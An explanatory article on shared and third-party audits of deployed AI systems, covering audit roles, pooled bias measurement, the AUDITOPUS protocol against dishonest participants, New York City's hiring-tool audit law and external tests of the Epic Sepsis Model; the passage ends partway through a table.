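# Collective and third-party audits of deployed AI systems by multiple institutions

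## What a shared audit is and who takes part

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system examines the system, or the company behind it, against criteria set beforehand. Institutions often depend on the same system. For example, several hospitals may buy the same diagnostic program, or several employers may screen applicants with the same vendor's software. Each institution usually has too little data, money or access to examine the system well alone. A collective audit is any arrangement in which several institutions share the work, cost, data or results of auditing one system. Banks and airlines were sharing audits before anyone proposed doing so for AI models.

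In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells a hiring tool to 20 employers. The tool scores each application, and each employer interviews every applicant who scores above a cut-off that the employer chooses. Each employer uses the tool on 200 applicants a year, 100 men and 100 women. The vendor is the auditee, the company whose system or practices the auditor examines. The employers are deployers, institutions that use an AI system in their own work.

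### Audits, evaluations and certificates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people use loosely for checking an AI system. An evaluation measures or characterises something, such as the share of women whom the hiring tool passes. Verification settles whether a particular claim is true, such as the vendor's statement that the tool ignores applicants' names. An audit may include both, but it also compares the evidence with a standard or a claim and reaches a conclusion that others can use. Even a good measurement is therefore an evaluation rather than an audit if it has no criteria attached. The international standard on the subject, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as systematic, independent and documented.

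Certification follows an audit. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) describes it as a way to document the audit's outcome, with a certificate stating that the system met the criteria. Accreditation means that an official body has recognised the auditor as fit to do the work.

Audits also differ by who conducts them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out three types. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a party to a contract with the company, or someone that party hires. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the developer and the users of the system. Some papers define third parties more broadly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a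 colleague from another department.

Under the stricter definition, an audit does not become third-party just because many customers share it. If the 20 employers hire an audit firm to examine their vendor, ISO would class the work as second-party, because the firm acts on behalf of customers.

### Five roles in one engagement

Accountants have defined the roles in an audit in more detail than anyone in AI has. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes their global standards, including *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance on matters other than past financial figures. Its roles apply to the hiring tool as follows.

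- The responsible party answers for the thing under examination. Here that is the vendor.
- The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria and produces a result, such as a table of selection rates by sex.
- The engaging party agrees the terms with the auditor. It could be the vendor, the employers or a regulator.
- The practitioner is the auditor, who gathers evidence and states a conclusion.
- The intended users make decisions on the strength of the result. Here they are the employers.

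One party can hold several roles. The vendor, for example, may engage the auditor and may also be an intended user, as long as it is not the only one. The practitioner, however, can never be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. An employer that tests the tool for its own purposes and passes its findings to the other 19 has therefore not given them assurance in the IAASB's sense. Under the standard, an audit is an attestation engagement if the vendor draws up the table of selection rates and the auditor checks it, and a direct engagement if the auditor draws up the table.

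Audits also differ in the strength of their conclusions. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gives an opinion on the result. In a limited one, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. Twenty employers who receive a limited-assurance report would be wrong to read it as confirmation that the system is sound. For the most capable AI systems, Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of assurance.

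The IAASB also concedes that a practitioner may be unable to identify everyone who will read a report, and allows the intended users to be limited to major stakeholders with common interests. "Relying party" is a wider term for anyone who acts on an audit report, whether or not they paid for it. A twenty-first employer that finds the report online and buys the tool is a relying party, even though it was not an intended user. Amendments from the IAASB (2026) cover auditors' use of outside experts, on whom an accountant examining an AI system will often depend. They apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

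### The model, the system and the view from outside

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A deployed system is the model plus everything an institution adds to it, including instructions, thresholds, data sources and the staff who act on the results. The 20 employers use the same model, but each runs its own system. An auditor who studies only the vendor's scores cannot tell whether a cut-off of 80 at one employer excludes more women than a cut-off of 60 at another. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the developer first, because an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the model it uses. They accept that high-risk uses also need their own assessments.

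What an auditor can find out depends on their access. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them inspect a model's weights (the numbers set in training), its internal activity and its development records. Grey-box access lies between the two, and papers define it differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term for partial views of the model's inner workings, such as the activity of some neurons or the probabilities behind an output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for a deployer's typical access to logs, prompts and settings, but not weights or training data. By the second definition, each employer has grey-box access to its own system, while a regulator who arrives after an incident starts with black-box access.

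Definitions of white-box access also vary. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* includes the input data, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) generally excludes the training data. An audit contract that promises "white-box access" without listing the files is likely to cause a dispute.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. In hiring, for example, an auditor can repeatedly submit the same application to a tool with small changes, which is hard to do with a human recruiter. The paper also says the answers are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the version that customers use, with the customers' settings. A vendor could instead supply a better-behaved version, which would be fairwashing (making an unfair system appear fair to those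 who examine it).

Testing without the company's consent avoids that problem but carries legal risk. Raji and colleagues cite New York University researchers who received a cease-and-desist order while studying how Facebook delivers advertisements. A safe harbour, which is a legal or contractual promise not to punish good-faith testing done under stated rules, would protect such researchers.

The simplest measure of bias is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive decision. If an employer interviews 50 of its 100 male applicants and 42 of its 100 female applicants, the gap is 50% − 42% = 8 percentage points. New York City's rules on hiring tools instead use the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Notice of Adoption of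 Final Rule*, 2023). For the women in this example, it is 42% / 50% = 0.84.

The choice between the difference and the ratio of selection rates matters when few people are selected. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by one point, but their ratio is an alarming 0.5. In the city's worked example, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women go forward, so the gap is also about one point, but the ratio is 0.979. Neither measure shows why the groups differ.

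### Four ways to share

| Form | What defines it | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled audit | Several customers of one provider commission one audit together | The 20 employers split the fee for one audit firm and agree its instructions |
| Joint audit | Several auditors or authorities carry out one audit together | A statistics firm and a security firm work to one plan and sign one report |
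| Parallel audits | Auditors examine the same system separately, and someone compares the results afterwards | Five employers each hire their own auditor, then lay the findings side by side |
| Recognised audit | Many institutions agree to accept one audit's report in place of their own | One auditor reports once, and all 20 employers have agreed to accept the report |

Of these, ISO defines only the joint audit, in which two or more organisations audit a single auditee. National audit offices have their own terms for working together. ISSAI's GUID 5203, a guide to auditing international environmental agreements, distinguishes concurrent, joint and co-ordinated audits, and ISSAI's GUID 9000 provides a model agreement and a checklist for offices that cooperate.

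The forms can overlap, because pooling concerns who commissions an audit, joint work concerns who carries it out, and recognition concerns who accepts it. An audit would be pooled, joint and recognised if twenty employers commissioned it, two firms carried it out together, and ten later customers agreed to accept the report.

Employers can share an audit without pooling their data by splitting the auditor's fee and having their records analysed separately. They can also pool their records by giving them to an auditor someone else has hired. Under New York's rule, an employer can rely on a bias audit that uses other employers' records only if it has also given the auditor its own records or has never used the tool.

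Suppose the vendor pays for an audit and shows the report to all its customers. The audit is not pooled, because the employers did not commission it. It is a recognised audit if they have agreed to accept it in place of their own. Otherwise the 20 companies have only received a report. New York's worked example comes close to this case: an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor passes records from several employers to an independent auditor. Under the city's rule, auditors are not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they have a financial interest in the vendor or in an employer that seeks to use the tool. The employer is still responsible for making sure the audit happens. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that employers may not use a tool unless they ensure that a bias audit was done.

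A second awkward case is common with large AI models. A developer about to release a model hires two evaluators under separate contracts, and each tests it and writes a report. This is not a joint audit, because the evaluators share no plan or conclusion. The two reports count as parallel audits, rather than just evaluations, only if each evaluator measured the model against stated criteria and somebody then compares the results to see whether they agree. Even then, if one evaluator had black-box access for a week and the other had internal records for a month, a disagreement between them may reflect the access more than the model.

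### Why institutions share, and the first objection

The simplest reason to share an audit is sample size. At an employer with 100 men and 100 women, a gap of eight percentage points or more would appear by chance in more than a quarter of years, even if the tool treated the sexes alike. If all 20 employers pooled their data, with 2,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The problem is worse for small subgroups. Another of New York's worked examples covers a single employer with 168 applicants of known sex, and some of its categories contain only four people, so one person moves the rate by 25 points. The city recognizes this problem and says that an employment agency with six months of sparse data may join an audit that draws on other users' records.

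Sharing an audit can also reduce each employer's costs. *Required Evaluations* (2024), in which the US government agency NTIA summarised public comments on AI audits, includes a US Chamber of Commerce estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" per audit. If an audit cost $200,000, 20 employers sharing one would pay $10,000 each instead of $200,000. The actual saving would be smaller, because the auditor would have to examine 20 cut-offs and 20 sets of records. Other commenters considered audit costs modest compared with the cost of developing the system. NTIA also noted the complaint that standards are scarce. Sharing an audit does not solve this, because the employers still have to agree on what to test the tool against.

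Bargaining power is harder to quantify. A vendor can refuse a request for development records from one employer that brings in a twentieth of its revenue, but refusing all 20 employers at once is riskier. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders who get non-public access at the largest AI developers usually get it through one-off contracts, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues also recommend consortia and subcontracting where no single auditor has enough expertise in testing, security and governance, which is an argument for joint audits in particular.

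However, the auditor may not really be an outsider. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, from confectionery suppliers to nursing homes, and classed ten of them as third-party. The organization being audited chooses and pays the auditor in six of the ten, and a regulator does so in the other four. All six require accredited auditors, but only two, for company accounts and for Californian greenhouse gas reports, make auditors rotate. All 13 systems give the auditor some way to get confidential information, which outside examiners of AI have struggled to obtain.

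From this they conclude that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the auditee selects and pays the auditor, the auditee sets the scope and access, and little is required after the audit. Their examples are two vendors of hiring software. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope, and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results. Pymetrics helped frame its auditors' questions.

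The objection is strong, but it is narrower than a complaint about who pays, on which there is separate experimental evidence. Accountants' rules partly address it. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner decides which procedures to carry out and must normally refuse an engagement whose terms restrict the work so much that no conclusion would be possible. But a vendor can comply with that rule by choosing a narrow subject for the audit. An auditor with full access to one harmless feature of the hiring tool can reach a sound conclusion about that feature, and 20 employers can then accept the report as though it covered the whole product. Recognition increases such a report's influence but not its quality. A pooled audit at least lets the customers choose the auditor and scope, though they must still get the vendor to grant access and promise to fix the problems the auditor finds.

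## Pooling data from several institutions to measure bias

When twenty employers pool data to audit a hiring tool they all use, the main benefit is a larger sample, and that benefit is easy to calculate. It is harder to interpret the combined bias estimate when the employers differ from one another, or to decide how much to trust it when some of them want the tool to look fair.

### What a larger sample buys

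Suppose the applicants are less evenly divided than in the earlier example. Each of the 20 employers has 160 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and selects about 30% of them. The measured gap between the groups would vary by chance from year to year even if the tool never changed. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For one employer it is

√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/160 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.081, or about 8 percentage points.

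Statisticians usually treat a gap as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error, or 16 points for a single employer here. If the true gap is 8 points, one employer's data will show a gap that large in about one year in six. Pooling all 20 employers gives 3,200 applicants from A and 800 from B, which reduces the standard error to about 1.8 points. An 8-point gap is then more than four standard errors, so the pooled data would almost always be enough to detect it. Pooled data from eight employers would give about an 80% chance of detecting it.

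The size of the smaller group limits the precision. If one employer doubled its A applicants to 320, its standard error would fall only from 0.081 to 0.077, but doubling its B applicants to 80 would bring it down to 0.063. An auditor recruiting employers for a pool should look for those with many B applicants, even if the employers are small.

The same arithmetic shows why ranking employers by their separate results can mislead. If the true gap were 8 points against B at all 20 employers, about three would still show a gap in B's favour in any given year, and the worst-looking one would probably show a gap of more than 20 points against B. These differences would be due to chance rather than to how the employers use the tool.

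The figure of 0.018 is valid only if each record is a separate piece of evidence. If the same person applies to five of the employers and the tool gives her nearly the same score each time, those five records contain little more information than one. The auditor would have to find such duplicates by matching names across employers, which is awkward if the employers joined expecting to share only totals.

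### When the total and its parts disagree

Pooling can also produce a gap between two groups that does not exist at any single employer. In the next example, employer X is lenient and employer Y is strict, and each treats both groups identically.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 |
| Employer Y | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 |
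| Both together | 84 of 120 (70%) | 36 of 120 (30%) | 40 points |

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a dataset can disappear or reverse when the parts are combined. The 40-point difference arises because most A applicants applied to the lenient employer and most B applicants to the strict one.

The paradox can also hide a gap. Suppose employer X selects 18 of 20 A applicants (90%) and 70 of 100 B applicants (70%), while employer Y selects 60 of 100 from A (60%) and 8 of 20 from B (40%). Each employer's selection rate is 20 percentage points lower for B than for A. Together they select 78 of 120 applicants from each group, so the pooled gap is zero.

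Both figures are correct. The gap within each employer shows whether that employer's use of the tool treats groups of its own applicants differently, which is what a rejected applicant or a court would want to know. The pooled gap describes the whole market that the tool serves. In the first example, B applicants get interviews less than half as often as A applicants, which matters even if no single employer caused it. Whether the vendor bears any blame depends on facts outside the table. If the vendor had advised Y to set a high cut-off because of who applies there, the pooled gap would be the better evidence.

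An auditor can answer the first question and keep most of the pool's precision by using a stratified estimate. The auditor calculates the gap within each employer and then averages those gaps, giving more weight to employers with more applicants in both groups. (A common weight is the product of the two group sizes divided by their sum.) For the table above, this estimate is zero, which is correct. When all 20 employers have the same mix of applicants, the stratified estimate has the same standard error as the simple total, 0.018.

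Averaging the employers' gaps loses some information when the mix of applicants differs between employers, since an employer with applicants from only one group contributes nothing. An average can also hide a 10-point gap favoring one group at one employer and a 10-point gap favoring the other group at another. The auditor can check for this by comparing the spread of the 20 separate gaps with the 0.081 that chance would produce. If the gaps spread much more widely than that, the employers differ and a single average is misleading, as has happened with medical AI tools whose accuracy varies between hospitals.

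### Sharing answers or planning the questions

Employers' records are one source of data, but auditors with black-box access can also generate their own by sending test cases to the system, usually within a limit on the number of queries. De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) asked in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* how several auditors should divide that work. In their set-up, each of m auditors measures the demographic parity gap for a different characteristic, such as sex or age, and may send R queries to the same system.

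Auditors can query the system separately and pool all the questions and answers afterwards, or they can coordinate beforehand. To coordinate, they divide the population into every combination of the characteristics they are checking for bias and agree how many queries each combination gets. Two binary characteristics give four subgroups, and m give 2ᵐ.

Take an auditor who studies a characteristic that a share p of the population has. She spends half her queries on people who have it and half on people who do not. If σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of a single answer in those two groups, then the variance of her estimated gap, which is the square of its standard error, is

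- σ₁²/(R/2) + σ₀²/(R/2) if she works alone;
- σ₁²/(R/2 + (m − 1)pR) + σ₀²/(R/2 + (m − 1)(1 − p)R) if the others share their answers.

When auditors share their queries afterwards, each auditor gains data from the others' queries, which happen to include people from both of the groups she is comparing. The extra queries can only increase the denominators in the variance of her estimate, so sharing afterwards always helps. For two auditors and an evenly split characteristic, sharing halves the variance, which cuts the typical error by 29%.

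De Vos and colleagues tested this on three public datasets covering health insurance, credit and reoffending, using the recorded outcomes in place of a model's answers. With two auditors, either kind of collaboration reduced the average error by 17.4% to 24.6%. As the number of auditors rose to five, how each one chose queries mattered less. They therefore advise large groups of auditors to sample at random and share the answers.

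Coordination did worse than expected. For a coordinated audit they give the variance as

Σ pⱼ² × (1/Rⱼ − 1/(pⱼN)) × σⱼ²,

where subgroup j makes up a share pⱼ of a population of N people and receives Rⱼ queries. If every subgroup gets the same number, Rⱼ is mR/2ᵐ. Five auditors with 500 queries each have 2,500 in total, so each of the 32 subgroups gets about 78. That is far too few for a subgroup that contains a sixth of the population, and far too many for one with hardly anyone in it. In the experiments, the error of the coordinated audits fell up to four auditors and then levelled off or rose at five, while the error from simple sharing kept falling.

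They also prove that the variance of such a coordinated audit grows without limit as auditors join. The proof assumes that some subgroup always contains at least 1/(2m) of the population, which they call an observation. This held in all 31 combinations of characteristics in each dataset they checked, but it does not hold in general. If five characteristics are independent and each splits the population evenly, every subgroup contains 1/32 of the people, below the 1/10 that the proof requires. The assumption also fails with three such characteristics (1/8 against 1/6). In these cases coordination does no harm, because equal subgroups need equal numbers of queries, and the variance falls in proportion to the number of auditors.

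The conclusion holds up better than the premise. The formula above gives the variance of an overall selection rate. For a gap, each share has to be taken within the group being compared, as the figures here are. Suppose every characteristic splits the population 70/30 and selection rates are the same throughout. With two auditors, the variance is 2.32σ²/R if they coordinate and 2.08σ²/R if they share data afterwards. With five, it is 1.45σ²/R and 0.89σ²/R respectively. From eight auditors onwards, the coordinated variance rises with each new member, although by then the largest subgroup is too small to satisfy the premise. Coordination does worse because the subgroups are uneven, which is common in real populations. In the health insurance data, two of the five characteristics split 85/15 and 82/18.

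All this assumes that the auditors draw on the same population and trust each other completely. In the paper, they are agents of a single auditor. But twenty employers each have their own kind of applicant, may not be allowed to share applicants' files, and may have reasons to make the tool look less biased than it is.

### Exchanging counts instead of records

An overlapping team has since taken up that harder case in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the fact that a demographic parity gap requires only four numbers from each participant: how many A cases got a positive decision, how many A cases it put to the model, and the same two counts for B. Employer X in the table above would send (80, 100, 16, 20) and Y would send (4, 20, 20, 100). Anyone can add these up and calculate the gap as 84/120 − 36/120 = 0.40 without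 seeing any applications.

This figure is pooled, so it is subject to Simpson's paradox. Biswas and colleagues cite the paradox as a reason to add the members' counts rather than average their separate gaps. Adding is correct for their purpose, which is to measure how one model treats the whole population it serves, though it seems to contradict the advice to stratify. The separate gaps were nearly useless for that purpose. When Biswas and colleagues divided a dataset among 20 honest members so that the members' data differed sharply, the middle 90% of the separate estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. An auditor who wanted a stratified estimate could calculate it from the same messages, since each member's four counts arrive separately.

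A simple exchange of counts is easy to corrupt. The team used a language model to judge whether online comments were toxic. It flagged 20.8% of comments mentioning Christians and 43.6% of those mentioning Muslims, a gap of −0.228. The team counted a model as fair if its gap was within 0.05 of zero. They then added two dishonest members to the 20 honest ones. Each claimed to have tested as many comments as the largest honest member, all of them mentioning Muslims and none of them flagged. This lowered the pooled rate for Muslims enough to change the verdict from unfair to fair. By the published totals, adding about 12,000 invented comments to the 17,622 real ones mentioning Muslims is enough to change the verdict. Adding a third dishonest member pushed the gap past zero.

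The false reports could pass as honest ones, because an honest member might hold only comments about one group. The usual remedy of taking the median, or dropping the most extreme reports, works badly because it also discards unusual data from honest members, which the pool needs to be representative.

### How AUDITOPUS checks its members

The team's answer is a protocol called AUDITOPUS, which spreads the audit over many rounds and has no central organiser.

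1. Each member draws 300 cases at random from its own records, never using one twice, and submits them to the model.
2. It adds the results to its four running totals, then signs them digitally.
3. It sends those totals to a few other members, along with the latest signed totals it has received from everyone else, so that each report gradually reaches the whole group.
4. Each member works out what every other member has added since its last report, and compares the addition with that member's own earlier totals.
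5. It sums all the additions, giving less weight to the inconsistent ones, and calculates the gap.

The comparison in step 4 uses three statistics: the share of cases from group A, the rate of positive decisions in A, and the rate in B. For each, the member calculates how many standard deviations the new batch is from the value expected from the sender's history. If 40% of a sender's past cases came from A, a batch of 300 should contain about 120, with a standard deviation of 8.5. A batch with 126 is 0.7 standard deviations away. The largest of the three deviations, capped at 8, becomes the suspicion score S, and the batch gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)². A score of 0.7 gives a weight of about 0.35, and a score of 8 gives 1/81. A sender's first batch gets full weight because it has no history to be compared with. Weights stay fixed once assigned, so a sender that submitted false reports cannot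 raise their weight by reporting honestly later.

The check works against a dishonest member that keeps adjusting its reports. In the simulated attack, each dishonest member looks at the running total every round and makes up the counts that would bring the overall gap closest to zero. Its first report is neutral, with half the cases in each group positive. If it then claims that all 150 of its new cases in group A are positive, that count is about 12 standard deviations above the number expected from its history.

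Biswas and colleagues ran this attack on two datasets, the toxicity comments and short biographies from which a model had to guess the person's occupation. Each run had 20 honest members and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. The percentages below are the share of runs in which an unfair model passed as fair.

| Groups and decision | True gap | No defence | Median | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
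| Men and women, "nurse" | −0.272 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Women and men, "physician" | −0.148 | 97% | 46% | 0% |
| Men and women, "teacher" | −0.063 | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| Christian and Muslim, "toxic" | −0.228 | 95% | 42% | 0% |
| Christian and Jewish, "toxic" | −0.190 | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| Black and white, "toxic" | −0.060 | 97% | 68% | 78% |

For the four larger gaps, AUDITOPUS never gave the wrong verdict, even when 19 of 39 members were lying. It failed in the last row, where the true gap is only 0.01 outside the fair band. There it passed the model in half the runs even with no dishonest members, because it gives less weight to honest batches that look odd by chance. Simply adding up the honest counts would have given exactly the right answer.

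All six models were unfair, and every group member who lied did so to make them look fair. The experiments therefore did not test how often AUDITOPUS would label a fair model unfair, or whether a vendor's competitor could join the group and make a fair model look biased.

The protocol also requires someone to approve the members and know who they are, because otherwise one company could join under 20 names. The honest members' records must together represent the population the model serves, and the model's provider must answer audit queries in the same way as ordinary ones. The dishonest members must not coordinate with one another, which is hard to ensure when they all work for the same vendor.

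The employers in the hiring example are also too small. One with 200 applicants a year cannot fill a single round's batch of 300. All 20 employers together have 4,000 applicants, fewer than the average member held in the "nurse" and "physician" tests. Smaller batches would give each employer a history, but a noisy one. When the team made the batches so large that an audit lasted only about six rounds, the failure rate in the "teacher" case with six dishonest members rose to 40%.

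### A member who lies consistently

The check compares members only with their own past reports, so a dishonest member can evade it by telling the same lie every time. Suppose a member falsely reports 150 A cases with 90 positive and 150 B cases with 15 positive in every round. The published scoring rule gives its second batch a weight of about 0.82, and every batch from the fourth on a weight above 0.9. Honest batches vary by chance, so the largest of their three deviations is typically a little over 1, and their average weight is only about 0.22. The check would therefore give the dishonest member roughly four times as much weight per case as an honest one. A more careful liar could add some random variation and be indistinguishable from an honest member.

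Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who behave consistently can evade detectors based on past behaviour. They reply that such an attacker can't adapt each round, which it must do to cancel out the honest reports. This reply is not very convincing, because their own demonstration with two liars among 22 members involved no adaptation. An attacker working for the vendor would also know roughly how large the true gap is before the audit starts, and could choose its false rates to match. Biswas and colleagues did not test an attacker who lies consistently, and under the published formula it would probably succeed.

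Detecting a false report requires evidence from outside the reports. For example, someone could randomly select some of the cases a member says it tested, submit them to the model again and compare the answers. The members would have to trust that person to see their records, and AUDITOPUS was designed to avoid needing such a person.

Stronger privacy would make the problem worse by hiding the individual histories that the consistency check needs. Counts reveal much less than application files, but if an employer's total changes on a day when one person applied, the others can work out what happened to her. One remedy is secure aggregation, in which each pair of employers agrees on a secret random number that one adds to its count and the other subtracts, so that the numbers cancel in the sum and only the total is visible. Another is to add a little random noise to each count. If the noise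 on the number of selected B applicants has a standard deviation of 1.4 people, it shifts one employer's B rate by about 3.5 points but the pool's by only 0.8. With either method, the members would need to run the consistency check inside the encrypted calculation, as Biswas and colleagues suggest. Cryptographic proofs can show that a member did the sum correctly but not that its figures came from the model, a limit that Biswas and colleagues point out in an earlier system called Fairness as a Service.

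### New York City's rule on several employers' data

New York City relies on an independent auditor instead. Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, requires the bias audits and impact ratios described earlier. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public.

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has assessed real candidates. These records may come from several employers, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on an audit of pooled records only if it has contributed its own. If there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. An employer with three years of adequate records may use either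 its own records or a pool that includes them, but not test data.

The condition stops an employer with poor figures from relying on other employers' data while withholding its own, but the pooled total can still hide those figures. Suppose 19 of the 20 employers select 30% of both groups, and the last selects 30% of its A applicants and none of its 40 B applicants. The pooled selection rate for B is 228 of 800, or 28.5%, and the impact ratio is 0.95. That ratio would not raise concern, and the twentieth employer may rely on it.

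The rule does not require a separate table for each employer. The city's guidance also allows companies to pool records even if they used the tool to fill different types of job, which is when Simpson's paradox is most likely. For employers X and Y in the first example, where neither favours anyone, the pooled audit would report an impact ratio of 0.43. In the second example, where both have a gap of 20 points against B, it would report a perfect 1.00. The rule sets minimum requirements, so an auditor can add a stratified estimate.

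For tools that produce scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. When employers pool their data, this is the median for all their applicants combined, and few employers set their cut-off at the median. A tool could therefore pass on this measure and still exclude most B applicants at an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

The city has not defined statistical significance either, and leaves the auditor to decide whether there are enough data. That discretion matters in the city's own worked example of a pooled audit, where only one impact ratio is below 0.8, the level under which US enforcement agencies generally suspect discrimination (the four-fifths rule of thumb). That ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 were selected. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor could also exclude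 this group from the calculation because it makes up less than 2% of the data.

The department states that this law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What reviewers found

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 bias audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to one industry report. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address.

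An earlier search, *Null Compliance* (2024), found 13 audit reports. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8 and a fifth had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting why other employers published no audit. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether it covers a tool, so a company without a published audit may be breaking the law or may have decided that it does not apply.

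Pooling itself was one of the weaknesses in the published audits. Gerchick and colleagues criticise "opaque data aggregation", along with missing demographic data and poor uses of test data. Readers need to know whose records are in a total to understand what it measures. The researchers also show that missing data can change an audit's verdict, since tools could often be in breach of the four-fifths rule once one allows for applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The city's worked example reports an impact ratio of 0.979 for women but leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. Including them would lower the ratio to about 0.81 in the worst case for women. The city does not allow auditors to fill such gaps by inferring people's sex or race.

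An independent auditor could in principle catch an employer that supplies false or selective records, depending on how the auditor works. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe the method of BABL AI, a firm that carries out these audits. Their criteria for Local Law 144 assume that the company being audited does the testing and submits its evidence, and the auditor judges the quality of that work. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves would be too involved to assess them impartially, but concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. This advantage of direct testing seems to matter more for pooled data. If a vendor has collected records from 20 employers and calculated the totals, an auditor who reviews only the vendor's documents is not much better placed than a member of AUDITOPUS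 to notice an invented set of records.

Enforcement was weak for the first two years. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had trouble spotting violations, particularly when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The Comptroller also found inconsistent intake of complaints, incomplete documentation, little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of bias audits (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

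The department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department asks. Stricter enforcement should make more audits public. It would not help the 40 applicants whom the twentieth employer turned down, because that employer's paperwork complies with the current rule.

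## One medical AI tool tested at many hospitals

Health care has a longer record of institutions separately testing the same AI product. Since 2021, researchers at several US hospital groups have tested the Epic Sepsis Model on their own patients. The model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its developer, Epic Systems, sells the record-keeping software that many US hospitals use. Most of the researchers worked for Epic's customers, so their studies are not strictly third-party audits. But the researchers checked the model against accuracy figures that Epic had reported, and reviewers later compared the results, so the studies are much like parallel audits.

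### Why Epic and Michigan disagreed

Epic released the first version in 2018. It uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a cut-off that the hospital chooses, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

Researchers mostly judge the model by its sensitivity and its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert catches. Lowering the alert's cut-off score catches more of them but raises more false alarms. AUC measures performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic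 Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63. With a cut-off of 6, the sensitivity was 33%, and only 12% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why the results differed from Epic's in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, while Michigan used definitions closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought it addressed a less useful question.

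Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off without the tuning a hospital would do, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But the cut-off cannot explain a low AUC, and with a higher one the model would have caught even fewer than a third of the patients with sepsis. The model also raised alerts in 18% of stays, or about 38 stays for each of the 183 patients.

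In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the model's measured performance depends on timing. They analyzed 77,582 hospital stays and changed only which of the model's predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
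| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
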